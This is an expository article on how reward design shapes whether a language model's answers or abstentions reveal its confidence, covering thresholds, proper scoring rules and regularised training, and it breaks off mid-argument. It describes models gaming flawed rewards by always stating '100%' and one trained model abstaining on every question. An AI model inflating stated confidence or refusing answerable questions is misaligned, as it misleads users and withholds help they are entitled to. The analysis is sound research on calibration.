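# Whether three-outcome rewards can elicit a model's true confidence

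## What it means to elicit a model's confidence

Language models answer some factual questions wrongly, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Eliciting a model's confidence means getting it to give some sign of how likely an answer is to be correct, either with the answer or instead of it. Developers can try to train a model to do this by grading its responses, turning the grades into numerical rewards, and adjusting the model so that it earns more reward.

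The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A three-outcome reward also distinguishes "I don't know" from a wrong answer. Typically, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ is called the error penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with this kind of reward, suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With other rewards, the model states a probability, and its score depends on how that probability compares with the outcome.

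Suppose a model faces three questions, and its best answers have chances of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 of being right. An observer sees what the model writes but not these numbers. Ideally, the observer could recover all three. Failing that, it would help to know that the third answer is much more likely to be right than the other two. The observer can tell two cases apart only if the model responds differently in them, so what the observer can learn under each kind of reward depends on which response earns the highest expected reward at each of the three probabilities.

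### Training on graded answers

In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model by grading its responses rather than giving it text to copy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a question, and each run draws one at random, which is called sampling. A typical training step samples several responses to the same question, has a grader score each one, and shifts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, sampled eight responses at a time and, in most of their runs, compared each one's reward with the mean reward of the other seven. Repeating such steps over many questions pushes up the expected reward, which is the average over both the questions and the randomly drawn responses.

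For example, three of the eight responses might be correct, four wrong, and one "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, each correct response scores 0.71 above the mean of the other seven. Each wrong response scores 0.43 below the mean of the others, and so does the "I don't know", so the step discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as it discourages error. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, as in the reward that *TruthRL* (2025) describes, the "I don't know" scores 0.14 above the mean of the others, while each wrong answer scores 1 below.

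Many training runs also subtract a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty from the reward, so they don't optimize exactly the expected reward. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their values at the start of training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty's usual weight as between 0.001 and 0.05. If a model at first abstains on a question 2% of the time and training raises that to 60%, the penalty at a weight of 0.01 is about 0.017, which is small beside a reward of 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained without a KL penalty in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

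### Why accuracy-only reward favours guessing

Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, and a correct answer earns 1 while everything else earns 0. Answering then has an expected reward of *p*, and abstaining has a reward of 0, so answering is better unless *p* is 0, when the two are equal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none.

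Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never optimal under this scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. They assume that every question has at least one acceptable answer among finitely many possible responses. Some response must then have a positive probability of being acceptable, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. The proof is about scoring tests, but it also holds when the same score is used as a training reward.

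A model that maximises this reward answers all three questions, and the observer can't tell from the answers that its confidence was 0.45 on one and 0.95 on another.

The same effect distorts comparisons between models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The figures for o4-mini were 20.6% right, 76.8% wrong and 2.6% unanswered. By accuracy, o4-mini does better. But if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. Most tests nevertheless report accuracy. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

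Teachers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) trace the "right minus wrong" rule, which subtracts a point for each error, to a 1920 article on true-false tests, and they count 21 scoring methods in the literature since. JEE (Advanced), an entrance examination in India, still penalizes errors. In the opening section of its *Paper 1* (2026), the right choice among four options earns 3 marks, a blank earns 0 and a wrong choice loses 1. A blind guess gains nothing on average, because it has a one in four chance of earning 3 marks and a three in four chance of losing 1. Dividing the marks by 3 gives λ = 1/3, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the probability of success is above the threshold *t* = λ/(1+λ) = 1/4.

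Examiners, however, mostly wanted to correct marks for luck, not to find out how sure a candidate was. The information about how sure candidates were is in which questions they left blank. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every candidate answers every question and the pass mark is adjusted to the scoring rule, a penalty does not change who passes. Blanks are also an imperfect measure of confidence in people. Kanzow and colleagues point out that a candidate with partial knowledge decides whether to answer partly by temperament, such as a taste for risk.

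### The terms, with numbers

*Success probability* (*p*) is the probability, given the information available to the model, that the grader will mark its chosen answer correct. If the model knows only that someone's birthday is in September, any September date it picks has *p* = 1/30. This probability reflects the model's limited information or computation. Damani and colleagues argue that a predictor with such limits can still be uncertain, even though in one sense no probability remains once it has chosen an answer, because the answer is either right or wrong. Success probability also depends on the grader. Terven and colleagues graded by matching text against a list of accepted answers, a method that can reject a true answer in an unlisted wording. If the grader rejected one in ten true answers, an answer with a 0.95 chance of being true would have a *p* of about 0.86.

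*Reported confidence* (*q*) is the number the model states for *p*. When the model writes this number in its response, it is called a verbalized confidence. On the second of the three questions, a model that writes "90% sure" has *q* = 0.90 and *p* = 0.55. The two can easily differ, and much of the subject concerns how to make them match.

An *abstention* is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". *Coverage* is the share of questions a model answers, so a model that abstains on one of the three questions and answers the other two has a coverage of two thirds.

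A reward is *incentive-compatible* if a truthful report gives the highest expected reward. Some plausible rewards lack this property. For example, suppose a developer wants to favour models that are sure and correct, and so sets the reward equal to the model's stated confidence when the answer is right and to zero when it is wrong. With *p* = 0.55, a truthful report of 0.55 has an expected reward of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, while a report of 1.00 has an expected reward of 0.55. Reporting 1.00 also gives the highest expected reward at 0.45 and 0.95, so a reward-maximising model writes "100%" on all three questions, and the observer learns no more about its confidence than under accuracy-only reward. Incentive-compatible rewards for a stated probability are called proper scoring rules.

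*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right over many answers. If a model states 90% confidence on a hundred answers and 55 of them are right, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. A single answer is almost no evidence of calibration, since a right answer is compatible with both *q* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.95.

Definitions differ on how closely the numbers must agree. Kalai and colleagues explain the options with the example of a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. Under a lax standard, the average forecast only has to match the overall share of rainy days. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on fifty days that stay dry, and 10% on fifty days when it rains, meets that standard even though every forecast is badly misleading. Dawid's stricter standard applies to each stated value separately, so it should rain on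 about 90% of the days with a forecast of 90%.

A model can meet even the strict standard without helping a reader decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it states the same confidence for its right answers as for its wrong ones. It lacks *resolution*, the degree to which stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second model also gets 60 answers right out of 100, but states 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is also calibrated and has the same accuracy, but a reader can use its stated confidence to see where the errors are likely to be.

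One common measure of this separation is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The always-60% model scores 0.50, the value for chance, and the second model scores 0.81. In the running example, the three success probabilities average 0.65, so a model that wrote "65%" on every question would be calibrated over many such sets of three, but the observer would learn only the average.

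Confidence can also have resolution without calibration. Damani and colleagues took a model trained on accuracy alone and used the average probability it had assigned to the pieces of text in its answer as its confidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this number ranked the answers fairly well, scoring 0.72 on the measure just described, but it was far off as a probability, differing from the actual frequency of correct answers by 0.36 on average.

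Neither property measures how good the answers are. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model has no calibration error if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

Evidence that a reward favours honest reports is not enough to show that training on it makes a model honest. Further evidence is needed to show that the trained model's reports reflect how sure it is.

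An ideal reward maximiser is an imaginary agent that has access to *p* for every question, can give any response, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. It answers every question under accuracy-only reward, and it always writes "100%" under the flawed reward above. These results follow from arithmetic, so no experiment could overturn them, but they may not describe any actual model.

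A trained model may not give the response that would maximize its expected reward. Training starts from a model with existing habits, uses a limited sample of responses, and adjusts parameters that many questions share, so a change that suits the 0.45 question can alter the response to the 0.95 one. A KL penalty may also hold the model near its starting point. Che and colleagues build their whole analysis on the difference between a rational agent facing a set of rewards and a model trained step by step on the same rewards. Terven and colleagues add that their own reward supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its probability of success. Only training runs, or a theory of how training changes a model, can show what a real model will report.

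Calibration cannot show whether a model's report matches anything the model holds internally, because it only compares reports with outcomes. Suppose two models both write "45%" on the first question, and both are calibrated over thousands of others. In one, an internal process weighs the evidence for the answer and produces the number. The other learned in training to write "45%" for questions about minor historical figures, and about 45% of its answers to those questions happen to be correct.

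There is also no one obvious internal number to check a report against. The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer can differ from its confidence that the answer is true. Damani and colleagues found that a model which reasons in writing has typically committed to an answer before it reaches the answer line. By then, the words are nearly certain to follow, whether or not they are true. On the first question, such a model could assign a probability of 0.99 to the words of its answer and still be right to write "45%" beside them.

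## Why a fixed three-outcome reward reveals only one threshold

Suppose a grader pays *a* for a correct answer, *b* for "I don't know" and *c* for a wrong answer, with *a* larger than *c*. An answer with success probability *p* earns *a* with probability *p* and *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Abstaining earns *b* for certain. Answering is therefore better when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* > *b*, which rearranges to

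*p* > (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the threshold *t*, which depends only on the three rewards. If the model has several candidate answers, the one with the highest *p* also has the highest expected reward, so the model only has to compare that answer's *p* with *t*.

This is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of labelling it. Researchers in that field usually use losses instead of rewards. In the simplest case of the model in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the loss is 1 for a wrong label, ε for a rejection and 0 for a right label, so rejecting is better when the best label's chance of being wrong exceeds ε. Putting rewards of 0, −ε and −1 into the formula above gives a threshold of 1 − ε, which is the same rule. When *p* is exactly at the threshold,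 both options are optimal, so there is always an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Asking a model with such a policy the same question a hundred times reveals no more than asking it once.

Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold where it was, because the ratio of *b* − *c* to *a* − *c* stays the same. Any rewards with *b* between *c* and *a* therefore reduce to the standard form of 1, 0 and −λ: subtract *b* from each and divide by *a* − *b*, which makes λ equal to (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *b*). A designer who picks three numbers has made only one choice that matters to an ideal reward maximiser. (If *b* is at least as large as *a*, abstaining is never worse than answering. If *b* is no larger than *c*, answering is never worse than abstaining.)

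With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the threshold is 0.5. Answering the three questions of the running example then has an expected reward of −0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. The model abstains on the first and answers the other two, and its responses at 0.55 and 0.95 look alike, even though the second is worth nine times as much to it on average. A different error penalty only changes which questions look alike:

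| λ | *t* | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | answers | answers | answers |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | answers | answers | answers |
| 1 | 0.50 | abstains | answers | answers |
| 9 | 0.90 | abstains | abstains | answers |
| 100 | 0.99 | abstains | abstains | abstains |

Marking the answers would help the observer a little. At λ = 1, over many questions like the second and third, about 75% of the answers would be right. But that is an average over the two kinds of question, so it does not show which answers are risky.

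The reward does not require the model to have a graded confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the threshold is 0.8, once a system knows *p* is above 0.8, learning whether *p* also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 would not change its decision. The paper builds on this to design classifiers that follow Chow's rule without estimating a probability. A language model could likewise earn the highest possible reward just by sorting questions according to whether *p* is above the threshold, and in that case it may have no finer confidence to reveal.

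### From three outcomes to any finite menu

Might a cleverer set of payments get more out of the same kind of scheme? The argument that it can't rests on three premises:

1. Every response belongs to one of finitely many kinds, and its reward depends only on its kind and on whether the answer is right.
2. The model gives the response with the highest expected reward.
3. The grader scores each question on its own and uses the same rewards throughout.

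The conclusion is that a response reveals only which of a finite number of intervals *p* lies in.

Suppose a kind of response earns reward *u* if the answer is right and *v* if it is wrong. Its expected reward is *v* + (*u* − *v*)*p*, a straight line in the model's confidence *p*. The line for "I don't know" is flat. The model chooses the response whose line is highest at its own *p*. If one line is at least as high as all the others at both *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.8, no other line can be above it at 0.7. That line would have to cross it twice, and two different straight lines cross at most once. So the values of *p* at which a given response is best form an unbroken interval. With *k* kinds of response, there are at most *k* intervals and *k* − 1 cutoffs between them. A three-outcome reward has only two kinds of response, answering and abstaining, so it has at most one cutoff.

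The reward reveals limited information about the model's confidence because the grader sorts the countless sentences a model could write into a few kinds before rewarding them.

Some simple questions cannot be asked this way. Suppose an observer wants a yes or no to "is *p* between 0.4 and 0.6?" "No" would have to be the best response when *p* is 0.2 or 0.9 but not when it is 0.5, and no pair of rewards achieves that. The observer would have to split "no" into two answers, "probably wrong" and "probably right".

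In the general problem, a respondent picks one of several statements about an uncertain event and receives a payment that depends on the pick and the outcome. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for payments that make the truthful pick the best one. *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia) shows that this implies, when the private information is a single probability, that truthful payments exist if and only if the question amounts to asking which of several intervals contains the probability.

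With more than two possible outcomes, a belief is a point in a space of probability distributions rather than on a line. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove that the responses must then divide that space into a power diagram, a type of partition into flat-sided cells. According to an abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, this is a stronger condition than convexity, which requires only that each cell contain every point between any two of its points. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the two conditions are equivalent, because every division of the line into intervals is a power diagram. A designer therefore has to use cutoffs but can put them anywhere.

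Coarse responses limit how accurately an observer can estimate confidence. Kahng and colleagues give the example of a university that wants to predict how many applicants will accept an offer and asks each one to choose "high", "medium" or "low". If the respondent chooses among *k* intervals of equal width, and the observer reads each choice as the middle of its interval, an estimate can be off by up to 1/(2*k*). No other fixed division has a smaller worst-case error. With two responses and a cutoff at 0.5, the observer would read an abstention as 0.25 and an answer as 0.75, and could be wrong by 0.25. In the running example, all three estimates are wrong by 0.20. Reducing the worst-case error to 0.05 would require ten possible responses.

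Certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed for students at University College London, is a finite menu with more than one cutoff. A student gives an answer and a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks according to the level, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6. The expected marks are *p* at level 1, 4*p* − 2 at level 2 and 9*p* − 6 at level 3, so level 2 overtakes level 1 at *p* = 2/3, and level 3 overtakes level 2 at *p* = 0.8. With the confidences in the running example, a student maximising expected marks would pick level 1 at 0.45 and 0.55, and level 3 at 0.95. The choice of level therefore separates 0.55 from 0.95, which rewards of +1, 0 and −1 do not, but it no longer separates 0.45 from 0.55. Adding levels narrows the intervals of confidence that lead to the same choice, but no finite number of levels removes them.

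Scoring the questions together, as Shah and Zhou do in a scheme for paying crowd workers, reveals no more about a worker's confidence than a plain penalty does. Their scheme, which Frongillo and Kash analyse, multiplies the scores for the separate questions instead of adding them. A right answer multiplies the payment by 1/*T*, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. It is the only truthful scheme for a skip threshold *T* that pays nothing to a worker whose every attempted answer is wrong. If *T* = 0.5, the full payment is 1, and success on one question is independent of success on the others, a worker facing the three example questions expects about 0.26 from skipping the first and answering the other two, and about 0.24 from answering all three or only the last. The worker's best choice therefore reveals only which side of 0.5 each *p* is on.

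Other joint schemes can reveal how questions compare. If a model may answer only one of the three questions, its choice shows which has the highest *p*, but not the value of *p* for any of them.

The fixed rewards in the third premise also matter, since cutoffs that vary between questions can reveal more. But making a reward depend on the question is not enough to vary the cutoff. *TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 treat all questions as equally difficult, and it proposes an abstention reward that depends on how often the model's own sampled attempts succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. The objection seems mistaken as a point about incentives, because a fixed threshold only sets the relative penalty for errors. It assumes nothing about difficulty, and hard questions fall below it more often. The proposed reward also leaves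 the cutoff at one half. When all attempts fail, answering earns −1 and abstaining earns 1. When half succeed, both earn 0 on average, and when all succeed, answering earns 1 and abstaining earns −1. The gap between the two options has doubled at the extremes, which may help training, but an observer of the ideal policy would learn nothing new.

### Two studies that move the threshold

If trained models maximised reward perfectly, raising the abstention reward would make them start abstaining on exactly the questions whose *p* lies between the old and new thresholds. Two studies have varied this reward while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1, so an abstention reward of *r* puts the threshold at (*r* + 1)/2.

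*TruthRL* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards therefore changes neither the training updates nor the threshold.

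The untrained Llama model, given retrieved documents, answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, and left 7.7% unanswered. Training with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else raised the share of right answers to 60.3% and nearly eliminated abstention. Training with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer produced 56.6% right, 19.4% wrong and 24.0% unanswered. This last model abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, so it mostly abstained where it should have. Across all the CRAG questions, about 74% of the answers it gave were right, but a reader can't tell from its choice to answer which ones it was only just confident enough to give.

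*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also used GRPO to train two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The main test was MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option. Training used about 8,000 questions, but testing used only around 100, so a measured abstention rate could easily be off by several percentage points. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model abstained. The Llama figures are from *TruthRL* and the others from Jha and colleagues.

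| Abstention reward | Threshold | Llama, CRAG | Granite, MedMCQA | Qwen, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | – | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | – | 100% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | – | – |

Abstention rises with the threshold in every column, as the theory predicts, but that alone doesn't show that the models abstained on the questions they were likely to get wrong. The evidence is better for Qwen. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 61% at the lowest threshold to 82% at the highest, whereas abstaining at random would have left it about the same.

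In the Llama results, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, while right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. On net, about 63% of the answers given up would have been right, which is within the 50% to 75% range where an ideal maximiser would switch from answering to abstaining. Between 0.25 and 0.50, the same calculation gives about 13%, well below the expected 25% to 50%. The comparison is rough because each threshold had its own training run, and the runs may differ in more than where the model stops answering.

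*TruthRL* concludes that an abstention reward of 0 strikes the best balance. But it measures this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the average training reward when abstention earns 0. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, at 51.6 against 49.2. If each abstention lost half a point, the model trained on −0.5 would score 23.1, below the 25.2 of the model trained on 0. A model that perfectly maximised its training reward would always score highest under that reward, and these models do so in two cases out of three.

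Granite departs further from the ideal. It refused every question at a threshold of 0.65, but at 0.50 it had answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Answering questions like those would earn about 0.43 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. This estimate is only suggestive because it is based on about twenty answers.

The starting point of training had an even larger effect. Jha and colleagues repeated the Granite runs after first training the model to copy prepared responses. In one version, "I don't know" replaced the right answer on a random 30% of questions. In another, it replaced the answer on the questions the model had got wrong. With an abstention reward of 0, and therefore a threshold of 0.50, the model abstained on 78% of questions without this step, 73% after the random version and 7% after the version based on its errors. On a set of mathematics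 problems, Granite never abstained after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. It had originally abstained on only 0.03% of them. With eight responses sampled per question, an "I don't know" would appear in about one group in 400, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

The prompt may also have mattered, since every run used one that told the model to answer only if certain, a far stricter standard than any of the thresholds. "I don't know" is therefore weaker evidence that *p* is below the threshold when it comes from a trained model than when it comes from an ideal one. Jha and colleagues take the larger model's steadier accuracy as a sign of "stronger internal calibration". But a model that only answers or abstains states no probability to compare with its results, and the figures fit equally well with a model that just sorts questions into those it will answer and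 those it won't.

### A stated confidence that earns nothing

Models often say how confident they are without being asked. Suppose a model answers the second question and adds "80% sure". The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so the stated 80% doesn't affect it, even though the number seems to give an observer more information than whether the model's confidence is above a single threshold.

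But the reward does not depend on that number, so it gives the model no incentive to make it accurate. At *p* = 0.55, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, an answer has an expected reward of 0.10 whether it is followed by "55% sure" or "99% sure". In the framework of Frongillo and Kash, two reports that earn the same reward in every outcome are optimal for the same beliefs. Stating a confidence therefore adds new responses but no new threshold, and a model that perfectly maximises reward could choose the number by any rule.

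The stated confidence may still be informative, because a model may have learned before this training to write higher numbers beside better answers, and the habit may survive. But the reward would not correct the model if it lost that habit. Training makes all the words of a well-rewarded response more probable, including the stated confidence. If "99% sure" happened to accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, the model could drift towards writing it everywhere, even on questions where it has little basis for an answer, without losing any reward.

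The stated confidence might also affect the reward by accident. If a grading model counted "40% sure" as an abstention, an answer stating 40% would earn 0 instead of +1 or −1. This would only reclassify the answer as an abstention, and the single cutoff would remain.

### Graded answer rates under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is a more serious problem for the one-threshold claim. The second premise no longer holds, because training maximises the reward minus a penalty, and the best policy may be to answer a given question only some of the time. How often the model answers a question can then track *p*.

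Che and colleagues work out where training settles in the simplest case, in which the model has one free parameter for each question. This parameter, *v*, is the log-odds of answering, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of answering to the probability of abstaining. An answer rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 88% to 2 and 12% to −2. Let *v*₀ be the log-odds before training and β the weight of the penalty.

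With rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, answering has an expected reward of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), or (1+λ)*p* − λ. A small increase in *v* raises the answer rate slightly, and so changes the expected reward in proportion to (1+λ)*p* − λ. It also changes the penalty, in proportion to β(*v* − *v*₀), and the constant of proportionality is the same in both cases. Training comes to rest when the two changes are equal, which gives

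*v* = *v*₀ + ((1+λ)*p* − λ)/β.

With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and *v*₀ = 2, the model begins by answering 88% of the time. At *p* = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives log-odds of −2, 0, 2 and 4, or answer rates of about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. For the three questions of the running example, the rates are 73%, 95% and over 99.99%. An observer who sampled each question a few hundred times could tell all three apart, whereas a single cutoff sorts them into two groups at most. The observer could also invert the formula to calculate *p* from the answer rate.

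But the calculation requires the model's original answer rate on the same question. A final rate of 73% means *p* = 0.45 if the model began at 88%, but *p* = 0.55 if it began at 50%. The calculation also becomes impractical at high confidence. The model abstains about 4.5 times in 100,000 at *p* = 0.90 and about 1.7 times at *p* = 0.95, so distinguishing them would take a great many samples. A user who asks once sees only one answer or abstention, which is not enough to estimate the answer rate.

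The grading also does not reward the model for letting its answer rate reflect *p*. At *p* = 0.3, each answer loses 0.4 on average, so answering 12% of the time loses about 0.048 compared with never answering. The model still answers occasionally because dropping to zero would add about 0.060 to the regularisation penalty, which holds the model near its starting point. The answer rate settles where further change would add more to the penalty than it gains in reward, and it depends on *p* only because *p* determines how much reward the model can gain by changing. The graded information is therefore a by-product of regularisation. Regularisation also moves the cutoff. Because the model began with a strong tendency to answer, a user who always takes its more probable response gets an answer whenever *p* exceeds 0.4, rather than 0.5.

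The result also depends on each question having its own free parameter. In a real language model, questions share parameters, and training can lead to quite different behavior, including refusing almost every question.

Even in the simple case, the graded information fades as the penalty gets lighter. Che and colleagues prove that the model's decisions approach Chow's rule as β falls towards zero, and that at any β they can be wrong only in a band around the threshold whose width is proportional to β. In the example with β = 0.1, the answer rate lies between 1% and 99% for every *p* from about 0.17 to 0.63. With β = 0.01, that range shrinks to between 0.467 and 0.513. The model then answers the 0.45 question about 3 times in 10,000 and the questions at 0.55 and 0.95 almost every time. Multiplying all the rewards by ten while keeping β at 0.1 has the same effect as lowering β to 0.01. Rescaling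 the rewards therefore can erase nearly all of the graded information from a regularised maximiser, though it makes no difference to an ideal one.

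## What a reward must do to elicit a probability

The statistician Leonard Savage headed one part of a 1971 paper on eliciting opinions "Yes, No, or Maybe is not enough". Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary, reprints long passages of it. Savage wanted experts such as weather forecasters and geologists to state their opinions as probabilities, and he studied payments that would give them a reason to state the probabilities they really held. A model that writes a number beside its answer likewise needs a reward that gives it a reason to state its true confidence. The reward has to depend on that number, but not every reward that does so gives the model such a reason.

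Suppose the grader pays *f*(*q*) when the answer is right and *g*(*q*) when it is wrong. A model with success probability *p* that reports *q* then has an expected reward of

*p* *f*(*q*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*q*).

The pair of functions *f* and *g* is a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if the honest report has the highest expected score, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. (Some papers, including that of Damani and colleagues, write scoring rules as losses, so the honest report has the lowest expected score.) Accuracy-only reward is proper but not strictly proper, because every report has the same expected reward of *p*. Eliciting *p* therefore requires a strictly proper rule. These definitions take the answer as given, so *p* is fixed and the model chooses only *q*.

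### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The oldest known proper rule comes from Brier, a meteorological statistician, in 1950. It subtracts the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. So *f*(*q*) = −(1 − *q*)² and *g*(*q*) = −*q*². The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines:

−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −*q*² + 2*pq* − *p*

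= −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero at *q* = *p* and negative everywhere else. For the second question of the running example, where *p* = 0.55, an honest report scores about −0.25 in expectation, and a report of 95% scores about −0.41.

The logarithmic score is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The derivative of the expected score with respect to the report *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which equals (*p* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). This is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above *p*, so the expected score has its only maximum at *q* = *p*.

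A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but a logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. It is 4.6 for a wrong answer reported at 99% and 9.2 for one reported at 99.99%. Users of the logarithmic score often cap the reported confidence for this reason. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) caps it at 99% in a version for four-option questions. On that version's scale, a right answer at 99% scores +60 and a wrong one −187.

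### Savage's curve and its tangents

There are infinitely many other proper rules, and Savage's 1971 paper gives a way to picture them all. With a finite menu, each response's expected reward is a straight line in *p*, and the model picks the response whose line is highest at its *p*. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) builds the general case by adding options to the menu, which brings the upper edge of the lines closer to a smooth curve that bends upwards. In the limit, every probability has its own option, whose line touches the curve at that probability and lies below it elsewhere.

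Let *V*(*p*) be the expected reward from the best report at success probability *p*. Savage showed that, for a yes-or-no event, a rule is proper exactly when *V* is convex (it never bends downwards) and the line for each report *q* is tangent to *V* at *q*. The rule is strictly proper when *V* also has no straight stretches. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory from McCarthy, who characterized the proper rules for any finite set of outcomes in 1956, to Gneiting and Raftery's complete characterization in 2007.

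A designer can therefore start from any convex curve and read the payments off its tangents. The tangent at *q* has a height at *p* = 1, which is the payment for a right answer, and a height at *p* = 0, which is the payment for a wrong one:

*f*(*q*) = *V*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*V*′(*q*) and *g*(*q*) = *V*(*q*) − *qV*′(*q*),

where *V*′ is the slope of the curve. The Brier score comes from *V*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). At *q* = 0.7 this curve has a height of −0.21 and a slope of 0.4, so a right answer pays −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 and a wrong one pays −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49. These are −(1 − 0.7)² and −0.7², as they should be.

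In the same picture, a model at *p* that reports *q* drops from the curve to the tangent at *q*, and its loss is the gap between them. Where the curve is nearly straight, the tangent stays close to it, so a false report loses little. For small errors the loss is about ½*V*″(*p*)(*q* − *p*)², where *V*″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The Brier curve has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so an error of a given size loses the same amount at any *p*. The curvature of the logarithmic score is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4 at *p* = 0.5 and about 21 at *p* = 0.95. Under the logarithmic score, a report of 54% when *p* is 0.50 therefore loses about 0.003, while a report of 99% when *p* is 0.95 loses about 0.041.

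Bounded payments limit the total curvature. If all payments lie between 0 and 1, no line can be steeper than 1 in either direction, so the slope of the curve can rise by at most 2 from one end to the other. The Brier score, shifted up by 1, reaches this maximum and spreads the rise evenly. Healy shows that every other rule within the same limits has less curvature than the Brier score somewhere. A designer who wants a stronger incentive for accuracy near 100% must therefore accept a weaker one elsewhere or allow a wider range of payments.

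A three-outcome reward also has a curve. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, *V* is 0 up to *p* = 0.5 and 2*p* − 1 after that, so it has two straight pieces that meet at a corner. Savage remarked that where such a curve is straight, a person has "no positive incentive to distinguish" between the probabilities there, and the rule is only weakly proper. Here the only curvature is at the corner, so the reward only separates probabilities below 0.5 from those above it, which is the one-threshold result again.

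### Why asking for a number is not enough

Suppose the grader pays *q* for a right answer and −*q* for a wrong one. This looks reasonable, since a confident right answer earns more than a hesitant one and a confident error loses more. The expected reward is *pq* − (1 − *p*)*q*, or

(2*p* − 1)*q*.

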